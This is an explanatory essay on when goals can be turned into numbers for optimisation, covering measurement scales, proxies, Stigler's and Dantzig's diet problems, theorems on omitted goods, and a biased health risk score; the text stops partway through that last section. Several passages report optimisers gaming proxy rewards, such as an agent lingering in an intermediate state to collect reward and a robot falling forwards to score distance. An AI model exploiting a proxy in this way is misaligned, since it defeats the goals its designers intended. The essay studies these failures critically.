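# When Can a Goal Be Optimised as a Number? The Measurability Assumptions Behind Objective Functions

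## What optimisation and prediction take for granted

Optimisation is the search for the available option with the best numerical score. It became prominent during the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union began to make large plans on limited budgets, from wood production to the allocation of air forces. Firms now use it to route vehicles and build investment portfolios, and engineers use it to train machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their rules from examples. Insurers and public agencies use a related technique, prediction from past records, to help make decisions that depend on people's futures.

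Optimisation and prediction both calculate with numbers, but the people who use them usually want something that is not a number, such as health or a good education, so they choose a number to stand for it. Whether the substitution works depends on facts about the world that calculation cannot reveal. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) observe in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that optimisation researchers mostly study how to solve problems, and assume that the quantities in them are well defined and measurable. In *Limits of Optimization*, Carissimo and Korecki (2023) doubt that methods that succeed in mathematics will carry over to society.

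### Objectives and constraints

An optimisation problem starts from a set of options, which one or more variables describe: the price of a ticket, say, or the number of buses on each route. An *objective function* is a rule that gives every possible option one number, which a procedure then tries to make as large or as small as possible. A *constraint* is a condition that an option must meet to stay in the running, whatever its score. With *x* for an option, *X* for the set of options that meet every constraint, and *f* for the objective function, the whole problem fits on one line:

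> choose *x* from *X* so that *f*(*x*) is greatest.

Whether a value is the objective or a constraint makes a practical difference. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. In one, a private company maximises profit under a contract that requires it to serve poor neighbourhoods to some minimum level. In the other, a public agency maximises access within a budget. Both schemes include access and money, but the services can differ greatly. A constraint gives no reason to do better than the minimum, so the company's most profitable plan will tend to give poor neighbourhoods only the service the contract requires.

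Using a function *f* to give each option a single number also assumes that any two options can be compared, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, a survey of the mathematics of measurement, name the two properties that such an ordering needs. It must be connected, meaning that of any two things, one ranks at least as high as the other. It must also be transitive, meaning that if *a* ranks at least as high as *b*, and *b* as *c*, then *a* ranks at least as high as *c*.

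Judgements of value can lack either property. Suppose a town council cannot say whether a new library would be better than a new swimming pool, and still cannot say when an extra reading room is added to the library plan. The council does not regard the original two projects as equally good, because if it did, it would prefer the improved library to the pool. No assignment of single numbers can reproduce its view. Majority voting can also violate transitivity. With three councillors and three projects, the library can beat the pool, the pool the park, and the park the library, each by two votes to one. Optimising an objective function will still select a project in these cases, but only by imposing a ranking that the council as a body does not hold.

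### Prediction as filling in a column

*Supervised prediction* means using past examples with known outcomes to learn a formula that estimates the outcome for new cases. For example, a table might list every flat sold in a town last year, with columns for floor area, age, distance from the station and price. A formula learned from this table can then estimate the prices of this year's flats, which are not yet known. The outcome being predicted, in this case price, is called the *target variable*, or label.

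The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces prediction from past data to 1693, when the astronomer Edmund Halley used records of births and deaths in Breslau to build a table for estimating the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year. Halley assumed that unknown outcomes would follow the patterns of past ones, so he didn't need a theory of why people die. Modern prediction still relies on that assumption.

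Finding the formula is itself an optimisation problem, in which the options are formulas and the objective is to minimise the error on past cases. Suppose three flats of 40, 60 and 80 square metres sold for 210, 290 and 390 thousand euros. Formula A multiplies the area by 5 and predicts 200, 300 and 400, missing by 10 each time. Formula B multiplies the area by 4, adds 50, and predicts 210, 290 and 370, missing only the last price, by 20. A common measure of error is the average of the squared misses, which is 100 for A and about 133 for B, so A is better. But the plain average of the misses is 10 for A and just under 7 for B, so B is better by that measure. Somebody therefore has to decide whether one large miss is worse than several small ones. Laufer and colleagues note that analysts sometimes settle this by choosing whichever measure is easiest to compute with.

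Squared error also makes the best possible guess for any case the average outcome of all cases with the same recorded features, as the Harvard lecture notes *Supervised Learning (in 1 Lecture)* show. The expected squared error of a guess is the scatter of those outcomes around their average, which no formula can remove, plus the squared distance between the guess and that average. Two flats with identical entries in the table therefore get the same guess, however much they differ in ways the table doesn't record. Cho (2026), in *The Irrational Decision by Recht*, a machine-learning researcher's reflections on a book about automated decisions, complains that people take results of this kind, which hold for a population, to hold for each person in it.

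Somebody also has to supply the last column, which holds the correct answers. *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on what machine learning can teach about human cognition, quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton's remark that "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature." Animals do not receive tables of correct answers. People make these tables, and their goal enters the calculation only through what they choose to record in the last column.

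### What an average assumes

Picking the highest of several scores uses only their order, so doubling every score, or squaring them all if they are positive, doesn't change the winner. But most objective functions add or average scores, which requires more than order. *Scale type* is the term for how much the numbers mean, and the standard classification comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Besides bare labels, such as the numbers on football shirts, the classification has three types.

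| Scale type | What the numbers convey | Example | Renumbering that loses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Hardness of minerals on the Mohs scale | Any that keeps the order |
| Interval | Order and differences | Temperature in Celsius | Multiply by a positive number, add any number |
| Ratio | Differences and ratios, with a true zero | Length in metres | Multiply by a positive number |

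Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, uses temperature to illustrate the difference between interval and ratio scales. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, since the same readings in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains Stevens's rule, which is to use only statistics that remain valid when one legitimate numbering is replaced by another.

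On an interval scale, rescaling the scores doesn't change which of two averages is higher. If every score *x* becomes *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, every average changes in the same way. This need not hold on an ordinal scale, where any numbers in the right order will do. Suppose three guests rate each of two hotels as poor, fair, good or excellent. These ratings are usually numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, but 1, 2, 6 and 7 keep the same order, and the hotel with the higher average under one numbering can have the lower average under the other.

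| | Ratings | Average with labels 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average with labels 1, 2, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | good, good, good | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Hotel B | excellent, excellent, fair | 3.33 | 5.33 |

Hotel B has the higher average in the first column and Hotel A in the second, although the guests' opinions are the same in both. Which hotel is better on average depends on whether the step from fair to good is more than twice as large as the step from good to excellent, and the guests did not say how large the steps are. The median, or middle rating, is "good" for A and "excellent" for B under either set of labels. Some comparisons of averages also hold however the ratings are spaced. If B's ratings, sorted from worst to best, had matched or beaten A's at every place, A's average could not have been higher under any spacing that kept the ratings in order.

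Some statisticians have criticised the classification. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that its users overlook both the early criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis. One difficulty is that an attribute's scale type depends on the procedure used to measure it. The Mohs scale only ranks minerals by which can scratch which, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, other tests of hardness yield ratio scales.

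### How numbers are earned

The representational theory of measurement says what a procedure has to achieve. On this view people earn the right to use numbers by showing that observable relations among things have the same structure as relations among numbers. Luce and Suppes explain it with rods. Two rods side by side show which is longer, and two rods end to end make a new rod. Write *a* ≿ *b* for "*a* is at least as long as *b*", and *a* ∘ *b* for the two joined. Length is measurable if some rule *f* gives every rod a positive number such that

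- *f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(*b*) exactly when *a* ≿ *b*, and
- *f*(*a* ∘ *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*).

Such a rule exists only if rods behave in certain ways, most of which can be tested directly. Joining *a* to *b* must give the same length as joining *b* to *a*, and adding the same rod to each of two others must not change which is longer. It must also be true that enough copies of a short rod will match any long one, which can't be tested directly. When all the requirements hold, the numbers are fixed except for the choice of unit, which makes length a ratio scale. Minerals can be ordered by hardness, but as Tal notes, there is no way to combine the hardness of two minerals, so sums of Mohs numbers don't correspond to anything.

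Amounts of satisfaction or learning cannot be physically combined the way lengths can by laying rods end to end, and by the 1940s a number of physicists had concluded that psychologists could not measure anything. Luce and Suppes agree that the classical models mostly did not suit psychology, but think the physicists were wrong to rule out other models. Later theorists found structure in how factors trade off. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, gives the example of rats solving problems under different combinations of hunger, reward and earlier training. If the ranking of their performances meets certain conditions, each of the three factors can be given numbers that, combined in a formula, reproduce the whole ranking. Addition and multiplication can therefore be meaningful even for things that cannot be physically combined, provided the ranking meets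 those conditions.

Philosophers disagree about how much of measurement this theory captures. Tal faults the older theorists for neglecting error, accuracy and calibration, which take up much of scientists' work. Michell (2020) rejects the theory altogether, starting from a realist philosophy of number. Rizza argues that several recent critics of the theory have separated the mathematics from the experiments it was meant to serve. This dispute does not affect the modest requirement that matters for objective functions, which is that anyone who adds two scores should be able to say what fact about the world the sum represents.

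### Constructs, indicators and proxies

A *construct* is the thing somebody wants to measure, such as proficiency in mathematics or the authenticity of a pupil's writing. An *indicator* is something people can observe and count, used to stand for a construct they cannot observe directly. A *proxy* is an indicator that somebody optimises or predicts in place of the construct. For example, a doctor who looks at a patient's daily step count among other signs is using it as an indicator of health. The step count becomes a proxy when the patient tries to maximise it.

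In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth distinguishes several ways a proxy can differ from the goal. Some proxies leave out part of what matters. Others include everything but weight its parts wrongly, for example by counting two goods equally because nobody knows the right weights. Others measure something different that has tended to correlate with the goal.

In prediction, the proxy is the target variable. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains that analysts commonly cannot observe the ideal target, so they choose one recorded outcome and evaluate the formula as if that outcome were the ideal. The result can depend heavily on which outcome they chose. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for the gap between the ideal target and the recorded one. Some constructs cannot be observed, such as a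 person's actual criminal behaviour. Courts use re-arrest instead, which also depends on where the police patrol and what people report. Other constructs could be measured with enough money and effort, but nobody has paid to collect the data.

### Seven questions to put to any system

A system that optimises or predicts a number in order to serve a goal relies on some or all of the following conditions.

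1. *Quantity condition*: does the thing to be measured come in degrees, with the structure that the arithmetic needs?
2. *Validity condition*: does the indicator rise and fall with the construct, and does it do so for everyone to whom the system applies it?
3. *Completeness condition*: is everything that matters to the choice in the objective function or the constraints?
4. *Combination condition*: can people trade the different goods off against one another, and does the formula state the rates correctly?
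5. *Attribution condition*: does the result really come from the person, action or system that receives the score for it?
6. *Predictability condition*: does the recorded past hold enough information about the outcome to guess it usefully?
7. *Stability condition*: does the link between proxy and goal hold when people or machines act to raise the proxy? (*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a statistical regularity or measure tends to fail once somebody uses it for control.)

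The answers have to come from outside the mathematics. Behavioral Scientist's *What It Takes to Make Good Decisions* argues that, for decisions in general, formal methods cannot determine how to frame a problem or how to make its attributes measurable. It compares crediting the calculation with the decision to crediting the light switch with lighting the house. The available records can also settle the completeness question by default. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of Data* warns that when people must justify their actions with data, the limits of data collection become limits on the values that count, even if everyone involved means well.

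### How exactly the conditions must hold

Cho argues that optimisation applies only where people can specify and measure the objective precisely, and where uncertainty is so low that a single best answer stands out. The book that prompted Cho's essay, *The Irrational Decision* by the Berkeley computer scientist Benjamin Recht, sets looser conditions. As Kun (2026) paraphrases it in a review, the objective must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, but it need not capture everything, provided the people with a stake in the matter agree that it is good enough for practical purposes. In a later post, *The Quantification Trap*, Recht (2026) also grants that making society computable brings dramatic benefits as well as drawbacks.

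Kun, who works on compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, adds that a clear objective does not guarantee that a problem will be optimised as a whole. A program's speed, memory use and power use are all measurable, but compiling has to be quick, so compiler engineers optimise the program piece by piece with rules of thumb.

People who work with data tend to settle for less than strict measurement rules require. Stevens conceded that psychologists kept averaging ordinal scores against his rule, and that the results were often fruitful. He advised caution and saw no use in a ban. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a target variable. They considered validity alongside simplicity, predictability, cost, and whether the target would carry over to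 other settings. When a candidate proved too hard to predict, they might replace it with another. Many admitted that the result was imperfect, and some projects ended because no available target was good enough. The interviews show that using rough proxies is ordinary practice, but they cannot show how often it did harm.

A small example from Neth suggests why no general answer is likely. Let the goal be the sum of happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* be at most 20. The best feasible point has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone, which is highest at *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of 4.25. Maximising this proxy makes a society that starts with 3 of each worse off, because its total falls from 6 to 4.25, but makes one that starts with 2 of each slightly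 better off, because its total rises from 4 to 4.25.

How far the second society pushes happiness also matters. It can raise happiness from 2 to 4 without giving up any beauty, for a total of 6. After that the resources run out, and gaining the last quarter-unit of happiness means giving up both units of beauty.

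## The cheapest adequate diet and what it leaves out

In *The Cost of Subsistence*, the economist George Stigler (1945) tried to find the lowest cost of a healthy diet. Nutritionists had already recommended many "low-cost" diets, but Stigler knew of nobody who had worked out the minimum. He looked for the cheapest combination of foods, chosen from a list of 77, that would give a moderately active man weighing 154 pounds at least the recommended allowance of calories, protein, calcium, iron, vitamin A, vitamin C and three B vitamins.

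Six of the seven conditions nearly hold for this problem. The exception is completeness, because people want more from food than nutrients. The case therefore shows the effect of leaving something out of the objective when the other conditions are nearly met.

### The linear programme

Stigler's problem is a *linear programme*, meaning that the objective and the constraints only multiply the variables by fixed numbers and add up the results. Roughly in the notation of the NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimisation, xᵢ is the amount of food i to buy, cᵢ is its price per unit, and aᵢⱼ is the amount of nutrient j in one unit of it. With bⱼ for the required amount of nutrient j, the problem is:

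> minimise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₇₇x₇₇
>
> subject to a₁ⱼx₁ + a₂ⱼx₂ + … + a₇₇ⱼx₇₇ ≥ bⱼ for each of the nine nutrients, and xᵢ ≥ 0 for every food.

The guide gives a small example with three foods.

| Food | Cost per serving | Vitamin A | Calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | $0.18 | 107 | 72 |
| Milk | $0.23 | 500 | 121 |
| Bread | $0.05 | 0 | 65 |

Suppose a day's food must supply between 2,000 and 2,250 calories and between 5,000 and 50,000 units of vitamin A, with at most 10 servings of any one food. The cheapest menu is 10 servings of milk, 10 of bread and 1.94 of corn, for $3.15. Corn costs more than milk per calorie and per unit of vitamin A, and it is on the menu only because milk and bread have reached their limits. Without those limits, the cheapest menu would be 10 servings of milk and about 12 of bread, for $2.91.

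With 77 foods the calculation is much harder, and Stigler knew of no method for it. He used a series of shortcuts to arrive at a diet of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans, which cost $39.93 a year in 1939 prices. He claimed that nobody was likely to get far below this cost, but not that it was the minimum.

In 1947 George Dantzig, a mathematician who worked on planning for the US Air Force, devised the *simplex method*, a general way to solve linear programmes. The diets that satisfy all the constraints form a many-sided solid with one dimension for each food, and at least one of its corners has the lowest cost. The method starts at a corner, moves to a neighbouring corner that costs less, and stops when no neighbour is cheaper. A diet at a corner never needs more foods than there are nutrient requirements, so the diets the method finds contain few foods.

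*The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) recounts the first large test, in which Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards gave Stigler's data to nine clerks with desk calculators in the autumn of 1947. They took about 120 working days in total to reach $39.69, so Stigler had missed the minimum by 24 cents, or 0.6 per cent. *Stigler's diet problem* (Gass and Harris, 2001) reports that the main change to the shopping list was that beef liver replaced the evaporated milk. INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000) reports that an IBM 701 computer took 12 minutes to solve the same problem in 1953, and that by 2000 an ordinary PC took less than a second.

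### Why the sums are sound

Prices and nutrients are ratio quantities, and they add up much as lengths do. Two pounds of beans cost twice as much as one pound and contain twice the protein. A basket of beans and cabbage contains the protein of both added together. Chemists can measure the nutrients directly, next month's beans will resemble last month's, and choosing beans for their protein does not change them. Nobody has to decide how much calcium is worth a gram of protein, since each nutrient has its own constraint and only money is in the objective.

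Even the nutrient data are imprecise. Dantzig recalls a passage in which Stigler worried about what counts as an apple. Depending on the variety, 100 grams of apple might contain from 2.0 to 20.8 units of vitamin C, and the amount also depends on how long the apple has been stored and whether it has been baked in a pie. An analyst can deal with this by naming the variety and testing a sample, but no similar test would measure how much worse a sixth day of navy beans is than the fifth.

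The programme omits taste and variety. In BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, Recht says of the cheapest diet, "You wouldn't call that a diet," though he also finds the attempt enticing. In a footnote that Dantzig paraphrases, Stigler wrote that government experts had, for reasons best known to themselves, recommended low-cost diets at twice the price. The extra money may have been wasted, or it may have bought meals that people were willing to eat. The programme can't be used to tell which, because it doesn't account for taste.

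Later researchers tried to account for what the cheapest diet leaves out. *Stigler's Diet Problem Revisited*, by Garille and Gass (2001), traces how dietitians and nutritionists extended the model to find more wholesome diets that were still cheap. *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* proposes to estimate how people's liking for a food depends on how much of it they eat and how often, and then to maximise total liking within a budget and a set of dietary limits. This objective is more complete, but it is measured in units of liking instead of dollars, and someone has to show that differences in those units are meaningful.

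### Dantzig plans his own meals

In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight. He had moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and he decided to use its computer to choose his food from a list of more than 500 items, with a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Cost no longer mattered to him. He thought the problem with diets was hunger, so the objective should be to feel as full as possible. He had no measure of fullness, so after much thought he used the weight of each food minus the weight of the water in it.

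The first menu was odd but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so all of it counted towards fullness. This one bad entry among several hundred foods was enough to ruin the plan. In an average, the correct entries would have reduced the effect of the error, but maximising picks out the highest value, and a large overestimate can put the wrong entry at the top.

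Small errors can do similar damage when an optimiser chooses how to spend its time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which an agent earns a large reward for reaching its goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. An intermediate state is useful only as a step towards the goal. If the proxy wrongly gives that state a twentieth of the final reward, an agent that maximises its average score will stay there for ever to collect it.

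Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods and ran the programme again. The second menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He dissolved four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. The requirements had left out a limit that most people would apply without being told. Dantzig set a maximum of three cubes, and by his account this was how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming.

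The third menu called for two pounds of bran a day. His wife, Anne, doubted that he would live to reach the hospital if he ate that much, and they limited bran to a couple of cupfuls. The next menu was almost the same, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran. The two foods had similar nutritional contents, so capping bran made molasses the best remaining choice. The model had no information about how much of such food a person can digest, and a limit on one item could not supply it.

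Anne then took over. She used some good ideas from the computer's menus in a diet of her own, and Dantzig lost 22 pounds on it. He told the story for laughs decades later. Because he meant to eat the results himself, he discovered each mistake within a day. Few optimisers have that advantage. His colleague Ray Fulkerson had objected that people in their field solved models for others to follow, not for themselves.

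### Why omitted goods fall

The bouillon cubes raise a general question about what happens to the things an objective leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) answers it with a mathematical model. The model is meant for AI systems whose designers cannot list everything they care about, but the mathematics applies to any optimiser.

In the model, a state of the world consists of amounts of L different goods. People want more of each good, and each has a minimum amount. Every good uses limited resources. The optimiser receives a proxy that depends on only some of the goods, and keeps changing the world to raise it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles at some state, every good the proxy leaves out is at its minimum in that state.

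To prove this, suppose the process has settled while some good that the proxy omits is still above its floor. Reducing that good slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and frees some resources. Using them on a good that the proxy includes raises the proxy. So the process had not reached the proxy's maximum, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled. The argument requires only that the omitted good takes up resources, not that the optimiser is hostile to it.

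Their main example is a platform that values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally. It can reach any combination of amounts whose squares add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so suppose the platform maximises only the sum of those two. They rise to about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. That is worse than starting with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, which total 18.

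Falling to the floor need not be a disaster if the floor is tolerable or the omitted good hardly matters. A second theorem gives conditions under which it is a disaster. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good, ignoring the floors, is *compact*. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. Optimising any incomplete proxy will then eventually push utility below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted good is low enough. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are sufficient for compactness.

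### When a proxy does more harm than doing nothing

Neth tests this result on the two societies that value both happiness and beauty but maximise only happiness, within the resource limit 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The one that starts with 3 of each has some resources to spare. If it keeps its beauty for as long as it can, it passes through these states:

| Happiness | Beauty | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
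| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Pursuing happiness helps until the spare resources run out. After that, the society has to give up beauty to gain more happiness, and by the time happiness reaches 4, the society has lost everything it gained.

Neth uses the other society, which starts with 2 of each, to show that compactness is too weak to explain why proxies do harm. Compactness holds in the example, yet this society ends slightly better off because beauty cannot fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −1, happiness would rise to about 4.29 and the total would be 3.29, below the starting total of 4. The theorem guarantees harm only when floors are low enough, and real floors may not be that low.

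Neth also finds compactness too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest value. If nothing can be worse than some level, then all affordable states are at least that good, and the set of those states is unbounded when the floors are ignored. But rescaling the society's total to run from 0 to 1, without changing the ranking of states, would not make its pursuit of happiness any wiser.

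Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the greatest true utility, at least one unmentioned good is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned good is above its floor now, and every feasible state in which that good is at its floor is worse than the present one.

Maximising the proxy cannot lead to the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and must eventually lead to a state worse than the present if Actual Balance holds. Both societies satisfy Minimal Balance, since the best feasible state has 3.32 units of beauty. Neither can reach a total above 4.25 without beauty, so Actual Balance holds for the society that starts with a total of 6 and fails for the one that starts with 4. Neth's more familiar example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Actual Balance holds for the department if no quantity of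 insignificant papers would be as good as the research it does now.

These conditions also require a weaker form of the quantity condition. Compactness still holds under the renumberings allowed on an interval scale but can fail under others. Actual Balance needs only an ordering of states, which may have gaps, and Minimal Balance needs only a fact about which states are best. Someone who denies that value comes in units can therefore still accept that maximising a proxy will eventually do harm. The results describe only where the process ends up, and Neth points out that conclusions about the short run would require further assumptions about the path.

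### Better proxies, or less optimising

According to Neth, the result creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to apply decision theory. Nobody can write down a *broad* utility function, one that is sensitive to everything that matters. A *narrow* one, such as income, is easy to write down but will eventually do harm if people keep maximising it. More measurement can resolve the dilemma if it doesn't use up too much value. In the example, maximising happiness instead of the true total loses about 2.4 units (6.64 less 4.25), so finding and pursuing the true objective is worthwhile if doing so uses up no more than that.

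Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider leaving the proxy incomplete but forbidding the optimiser to change anything the proxy omits. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. This suggests a narrower completeness condition, in which an omission is harmless as long as the procedure cannot affect the thing omitted. Stigler's programme could safely omit the weather, for example, because the choice of diet doesn't affect it. It is harder to protect a long list of goods that nobody has fully written down.

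They also consider changing the proxy as the world changes. If the optimiser might do anything that raises its score, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately, since it could destroy a good the proxy omits for a tiny gain. If it wastes nothing, people can have it optimise the goods for which a unit of resources currently adds most to utility, let it run briefly, and then choose again. A combined method, which trades the most valuable use of resources against the least valuable and holds everything else fixed, converges on the best state. Neth objects that this requires measuring every good and true utility, and that the proxy was introduced because such measurement is difficult.

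Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", is more modest. People pursue the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse overall, and then look for a better one. They only need to know whether life is getting better or worse. In the table above, a society that stopped at the turning point would reach 6.58, very close to the best possible 6.64. But the method works only if people notice the turning point. Harm may have some other cause, and it usually takes longer to appear than it did with the four bouillon cubes in a cup of hot water. Even when people do notice, an institution may have legal reasons to carry on.

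### Which problems suit optimisation

Recht's book describes a "sweet spot" for mathematical methods. As Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them* explains, statistics adds nothing when a treatment always works and cannot help when outcomes vary too wildly, but it is useful in between. Machine learning likewise suits problems that have no neat solution but enough regularity for a useful approximation. Apart from generalities, nobody can say in advance which problems qualify, and the way to find out is to build something and see whether it works.

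Carissimo and Korecki divide the possible failures into three kinds. An *object limit* arises when the model misrepresents the thing it stands for. This is a particular danger in modelling societies, which are always subject to influences from outside the model. An *objective limit* concerns the choice of goal. Their example is a shopper who refuses to compare apples with oranges and can afford ten apples, five of each, or one apple and nine oranges. The shopper can rule out four apples and five oranges, because five of each is affordable, but can't calculate which of the first three options to choose. Stigler avoided this problem by minimising cost alone and making every nutrient a constraint.

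Even a clear goal can be a poor guide to the next step. In an example Carissimo and Korecki mention, a robot is learning to walk. If the measure of progress is distance, falling forwards counts as an improvement and bending the legs does not, although the robot must bend its legs to walk. A linear programme has no such dead ends, because a corner with no cheaper neighbour is the cheapest corner.

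Their *process limit* applies when optimising alters the thing being optimised. If someone weighs the fish in an aquarium one at a time to find the heaviest, some will overeat from stress and others will defecate, so their weights will change. People can also change their behaviour on purpose to score well. One man's diet does not affect market prices, but if a whole army followed it, the price of navy beans would probably rise and the diet would no longer be the cheapest.

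Laufer and colleagues look instead at the choices people make when setting up a problem. They consider a firm that makes custom shirts and minimises what it pays for cloth. The cheapest supplier may have a dangerous factory. The firm may not have known this, or it may have left working conditions out of the formula on purpose. The formula would be the same either way, so assigning responsibility requires evidence about the people who wrote it.

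Once a value is included, someone must still decide whether to treat it as an objective or a constraint. In practice, safety acts more like a constraint on car design, even though car makers like to call it their highest aim, because a car designed only for safety would never be driven. A decision can also be defined too narrowly. A transport authority that fixes the number of carpool lanes before setting the toll ignores the fact that each affects the best choice of the other. Laufer and colleagues add that calling a decision optimal does not justify it, because "optimal" means only that the option scored best under the chosen formula.

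### The case for an incomplete model

Dantzig would have answered that the planners he knew did worse without a formula. The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization* recounts that there were an astronomical number of possible military plans. The people in charge said they had considered them all, which was impossible, and relied on experience and mature judgement. An incomplete model should be compared with that way of deciding as well as with a perfect model. The diet problem offers evidence for both sides. Stigler came within 0.6 per cent of the minimum without the simplex method, but the official experts' low-cost diets were twice as expensive. Nobody could say how much of the difference paid for palatability until somebody had calculated the minimum.

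Chip design is a stronger example. Programmable Mutter describes how engineers made an unmanageable problem tractable by building circuits from "standard cells", ready-made blocks that a computer could arrange. The computer used *simulated annealing*, a method that makes random changes and keeps those that help, but at first also keeps some that don't, so that it doesn't get stuck on a poor arrangement. The simplification ruled out many possible designs, but it produced faster chips, which could then run more demanding optimisation programs. Kun retells Recht's account of how this approach spread through a company founded in 1983, and adds that annealing no longer seems central to the methods engineers use to optimise chips.

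Logistics works with rough models too. Laufer and colleagues describe a delivery firm that plans its routes as if every lorry used a fixed amount of fuel per mile, regardless of speed or traffic lights. The assumption is false, but it saves a lot of measurement, and a driver who runs low can stop for fuel. *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*, Back of Mind's review of Recht's book, defends the general habit, arguing that people whose only tool is a hammer are sensible to check which of their problems hammering would improve.

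Once an omission is known, a new constraint can often repair it, and in a linear programme it is easy to calculate how much the constraint changes the optimal value. In the corn, milk and bread example, raising the limits on milk and bread from 10 servings to 11 cuts the cost from $3.15 to $2.99, so keeping the stricter limits for variety costs 16 cents a day. The Ideas Letter suggests using constraints for public purposes too, for instance by setting firm limits on inequality and accepting some loss of efficiency. But a constraint deals only with an omission that somebody has noticed, and it may deal with only one form of that omission, as the molasses example showed.

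Constraints also do not settle disagreements about what to pursue. According to Programmable Mutter, Recht argues that chips were easy to optimise because engineers could isolate them and control them completely, which nobody can do with a society. When a town must choose between a playground and a fire station, its residents may know exactly what each would cost and still not agree on a function to minimise.

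Calculating a minimum-cost diet can help with public decisions even when nobody intends to eat it. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) uses the origin of the US poverty line to show why the cost of an adequate diet matters. In the early 1960s the average family spent a third of its income on food, so Mollie Orshansky, a government economist, proposed a poverty line at three times the cost of a cheap but adequate diet. Incomes could be compared with this line whether or not families ate that diet.

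## A health risk score that predicted cost in place of illness

Health systems in the United States have used the cost of medical care to decide which patients need extra help, much as Orshansky used the cost of food to define who was poor. They run "high-risk care management" programmes that provide people with complex illnesses with dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places in these programmes are expensive, so health systems rely on software that gives each patient a risk score. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people in the country each year.

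*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The score accurately predicted its target variable, the patient's medical costs in the coming year. But the validity condition failed because equal costs did not mean equal illness in the two groups.

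### How cost came to stand for need

A health system wants to enrol the patients who would benefit most from the programme. That benefit is a causal effect, the difference between how a patient would do with the programme and without it, and nobody can observe both. Developers therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, so they only had to predict need. They measured need by the next year's medical spending.

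Spending was an attractive measure because sicker people receive more care on average, and insurers record what they pay for it. The programme also aimed to save money, and the costliest patients seemed to offer the most room for savings. Predicting cost was standard across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools.

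But spending depends on the care people get as well as the care they need. Obermeyer and colleagues give two main explanations for why Black patients get less care. One is poverty, which can keep even insured people from seeing a doctor if they lack transport, child care or time off work. The other is how the health system treats Black patients and how much they trust it. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those with a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

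### Equal scores, unequal illness

Outsiders usually have to guess how commercial algorithms work, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the target variable and the patients' later health records. Their sample came from the primary care patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and included 6,079 people who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all of them insured.

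The software calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

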